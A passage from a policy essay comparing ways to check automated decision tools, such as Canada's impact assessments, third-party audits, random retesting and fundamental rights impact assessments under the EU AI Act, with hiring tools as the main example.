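Canada relies more on publication. Its *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use a system to make or support administrative decisions. Officials answer a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards, and an online tool converts the answers into an impact level from I to IV. The department must publish the result.

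A few generous answers about safeguards can remove the most important safeguard, the requirement that a human make the final decision. A system with 58 per cent of the possible risk points is at level III, where that requirement applies. If the department claims at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, the tool takes 15 per cent off the risk score, which falls to about 49 per cent, or level II, where the system may decide without direct human involvement. Publication lets outsiders see and dispute the department's answers, which is a real advantage over an unpublished FRIA.

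But outsiders can dispute only what departments publish. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University and colleagues released the *Tracking Automated Government Register*, which listed 303 automated tools that Canadian government agencies had used or tried. The official portal then held 18 assessments. Many of the 303 tools fall outside the Directive, for example because they predate it or don't support decisions about people, so a missing assessment is not necessarily a violation. New York has the same problem with employers.

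Requiring organisations to publish their reasons for claiming an exemption would help in both places. The AI Act originally did this in part by including a summary of a provider's grounds in the EU database, but the Omnibus removed that summary.

### Proposals for independent checking

*Who Audits the Auditors?* (Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, 2022) surveyed 152 people who work on algorithm audits. It recommends mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and direct involvement of the people most likely to be harmed. Other proposals change who pays, who tests or what the tester can see. The table compares them for a tool like the one in the example.

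| Proposal | Cost | Confidentiality | Competence | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory third-party audits | High, since every tool needs one | Manageable by contract | Too few auditors | Weak if the provider chooses and pays |
| Auditors paid from a common pool | High, plus administration | Manageable by contract | Too few auditors | Strong |
| Random retesting by authorities | Moderate, since it covers a sample | Good, as officials have a duty of secrecy | Authorities must hire testers | Strong, except for the state's own systems |
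| Published assessments | Low | Hardest, though results reveal less than code | Depends on who reads them | Strong |
| Participation of affected people | Moderate, if they receive pay | Manageable with summaries | Strong on harms, often weak on statistics | Depends on who selects them |
| Deeper access to models and data | Moderate to high | Needs secure premises or remote access | Demands the most skill | No effect by itself |

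**Audits and the common pool.** A third-party audit is reliable only if the auditor is free to report a failure. Auditors lacked that freedom under Gujarat's old system, and the results were bad. PIP's notified body missed a fraud even though it was formally independent. A common pool would address auditors' conflict of interest. Providers could pay a levy based on sales, and the authority would assign auditors and retest a sample of their results.

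The Omnibus adopts part of this idea. For high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises and that need a third-party assessment, the Commission chooses the notified body, which acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider still pays that body directly but can't hire another one in the hope of an easier assessment. The rule affects few systems, and it doesn't cover a hiring tool, which needs no third-party assessment.

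**Random retesting.** Suppose a provider with annual sales of €5 million can save €100,000 by skipping proper tests. An authority retests 2 per cent of tools each year and detects 80 per cent of the bad ones it retests. The maximum fine for a small company would be 3 per cent of its turnover, or €150,000. The expected fine is 0.02 × 0.8 × €150,000, or €2,400 a year, which is too little to deter the provider. If the authority also withdrew the tool and the provider lost a year's sales, the expected loss would rise by about €80,000, making withdrawal a much stronger deterrent than the fine.

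The authority might also find more failures by choosing which tools to test. In a second experiment in Gujarat, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled inspections for a random half of the plants, but compliance hardly improved. They estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution about three times as much as the same number of random ones, because officials already knew where the extreme polluters were. Authorities for AI don't have that local knowledge yet. Random tests would help them acquire it, and would also let them estimate the overall failure rate, which published evaluations can't provide. If 12 of 60 randomly chosen tools failed, the estimated failure rate would be 20 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval of about 12 to 32 per cent.

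**Publication and trade secrets.** Providers can fairly object to publishing code, training data or a complete list of the features that raise a score, since applicants could exploit such a list. The objection is much weaker for results, because a competitor can't rebuild the ranking tool from its recall for care workers. Where secrecy is justified, someone other than the company can decide how far it extends. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a data protection case about an automated credit check, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs the interests.

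**Affected people.** Amsterdam's Participation Council questioned whether the city should score every welfare applicant at all, which repeating Smart Check's tests would not have settled. The case showed that participants who have no power to delay a project can improve its details without changing the main decision. Participation also works best early, and people who live on benefits or are looking for work can't reasonably be expected to take part unpaid.

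*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors who can only send inputs and read outputs will miss faults. With the model's parameters, they can search for failures more efficiently and investigate the causes. The paper argues that they also need the developer's documentation, training data and internal test results. This is persuasive for a general-purpose model, where nobody can try more than a tiny share of possible inputs. For the ranking tool, a checker could answer the main questions about who gets recommended using outputs on a few thousand well-chosen CVs. The checker would need more access if the tool passed every test but applicants kept reporting the same kind of error.

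Access is of little use to people who can't interpret what they see. Buscemi and colleagues describe an engineer who looks for a benchmark when asked to "assess robustness", and a lawyer who reads the same requirement and thinks of obligations and the state of the art. Neither can easily check the other's work. Staff numbers also limit how much can be checked. The Commission's unit for evaluating advanced general-purpose models has 36 people, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). National authorities will have to cover hiring, credit, education and much else, and many will compete for the same specialists.

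For hiring tools, the best combination is probably a standard set of published results with random retesting, paid for by a levy on providers. This would cost less than auditing every tool and would check the numbers that buyers and applicants use. Full audits could then be reserved for tools that fail a retest or attract credible complaints. New York's experience suggests that the authority must also be able to find out who uses these tools, including private employers.

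### The case for self-assessment

The case for self-assessment is stronger than its critics usually allow. The provider knows its system best and can test each new version before release. An outside auditor sees one version, and customers may be using another by the time the certificate arrives. A mandatory audit also costs a small provider about as much as a large one, which may reduce competition without making the tools safer. If few people are competent to check AI, it makes sense for them to check the tools that look dangerous rather than every interview scheduler and CV sorter.

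Later enforcement can also be tough, because an authority that finds a bad tool can order changes, impose a fine or take the tool off the market. It can also use the records that the provider wrote in advance as evidence against the provider. The second Gujarat experiment supports this reasoning, because officials who chose their own targets achieved more than those who followed a random list.

The argument for self-assessment assumes that somebody notices the harm and tells an authority able to act. That assumption holds fairly well for a lift that stops between floors. But a qualified care worker who is never invited to an interview has no visible failure to report, and some member states had no authority in place to receive a report. Self-assessment is therefore defensible for hiring tools only if authorities also look for failures without waiting for complaints. It saves providers money,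 but that doesn't help the applicants harmed by undetected mistakes.

### Judging the quality of a FRIA

All these proposals work better for test results than for a FRIA. An authority can repeat a recall test but has no equivalent way to check whether the city was right to call a risk to non-discrimination "high". Nobody has settled what a good FRIA is. The official template may standardise the questions, but a full set of answers would satisfy only the second depth.

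Competent assessors may also disagree. When Siqueira de Cerqueira and colleagues gave five AI ethics experts the documentation of a medical imaging tool, three classified it as high-risk, one as prohibited, and one couldn't tell. All five agreed that a résumé tool was high-risk. Rating how severely a system interferes with a right is harder than classifying the system. Researchers could give the same case to twenty assessors and compare their ratings. Until somebody does this on a reasonable scale, an authority can't know whether a city's unusual rating reflects poor work or ordinary disagreement.

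Results in use are also an imperfect guide to the quality of an assessment, because they depend partly on luck. A careless city may happen to buy a good tool. It is fairest to judge the assessment against what the city could have known at the time. If the city's own test showed a large disadvantage for people with long gaps in their CVs, and the city rated the risk as low in its fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA), the assessment was bad whatever happened afterwards.

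The consequences of a bad FRIA are also unclear. The Act lists the infringements that can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover. The list includes deployers' general duties under Article 26, but not Article 27. Penalties for a missing or worthless FRIA therefore depend mostly on national law, and each state decides whether its public authorities can be fined. The AI Office can fine the companies it supervises for infringements outside that list, but it doesn't supervise the city.

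It is also unsettled which authority should judge the city's reasoning. The market surveillance authority receives the FRIA, but the equality body, which knows more about discrimination, has to request it. The two must now cooperate, but the Act doesn't determine whose view prevails if they disagree.

Even without settling these questions, the city could improve its assessment by writing its main judgements as predictions, for example that recruiters will correct at least half of the tool's mistakes, or that fewer than 10 per cent of applications from qualified people with foreign diplomas will go unread. After a year, anyone with access to the records could check whether the predictions came true.
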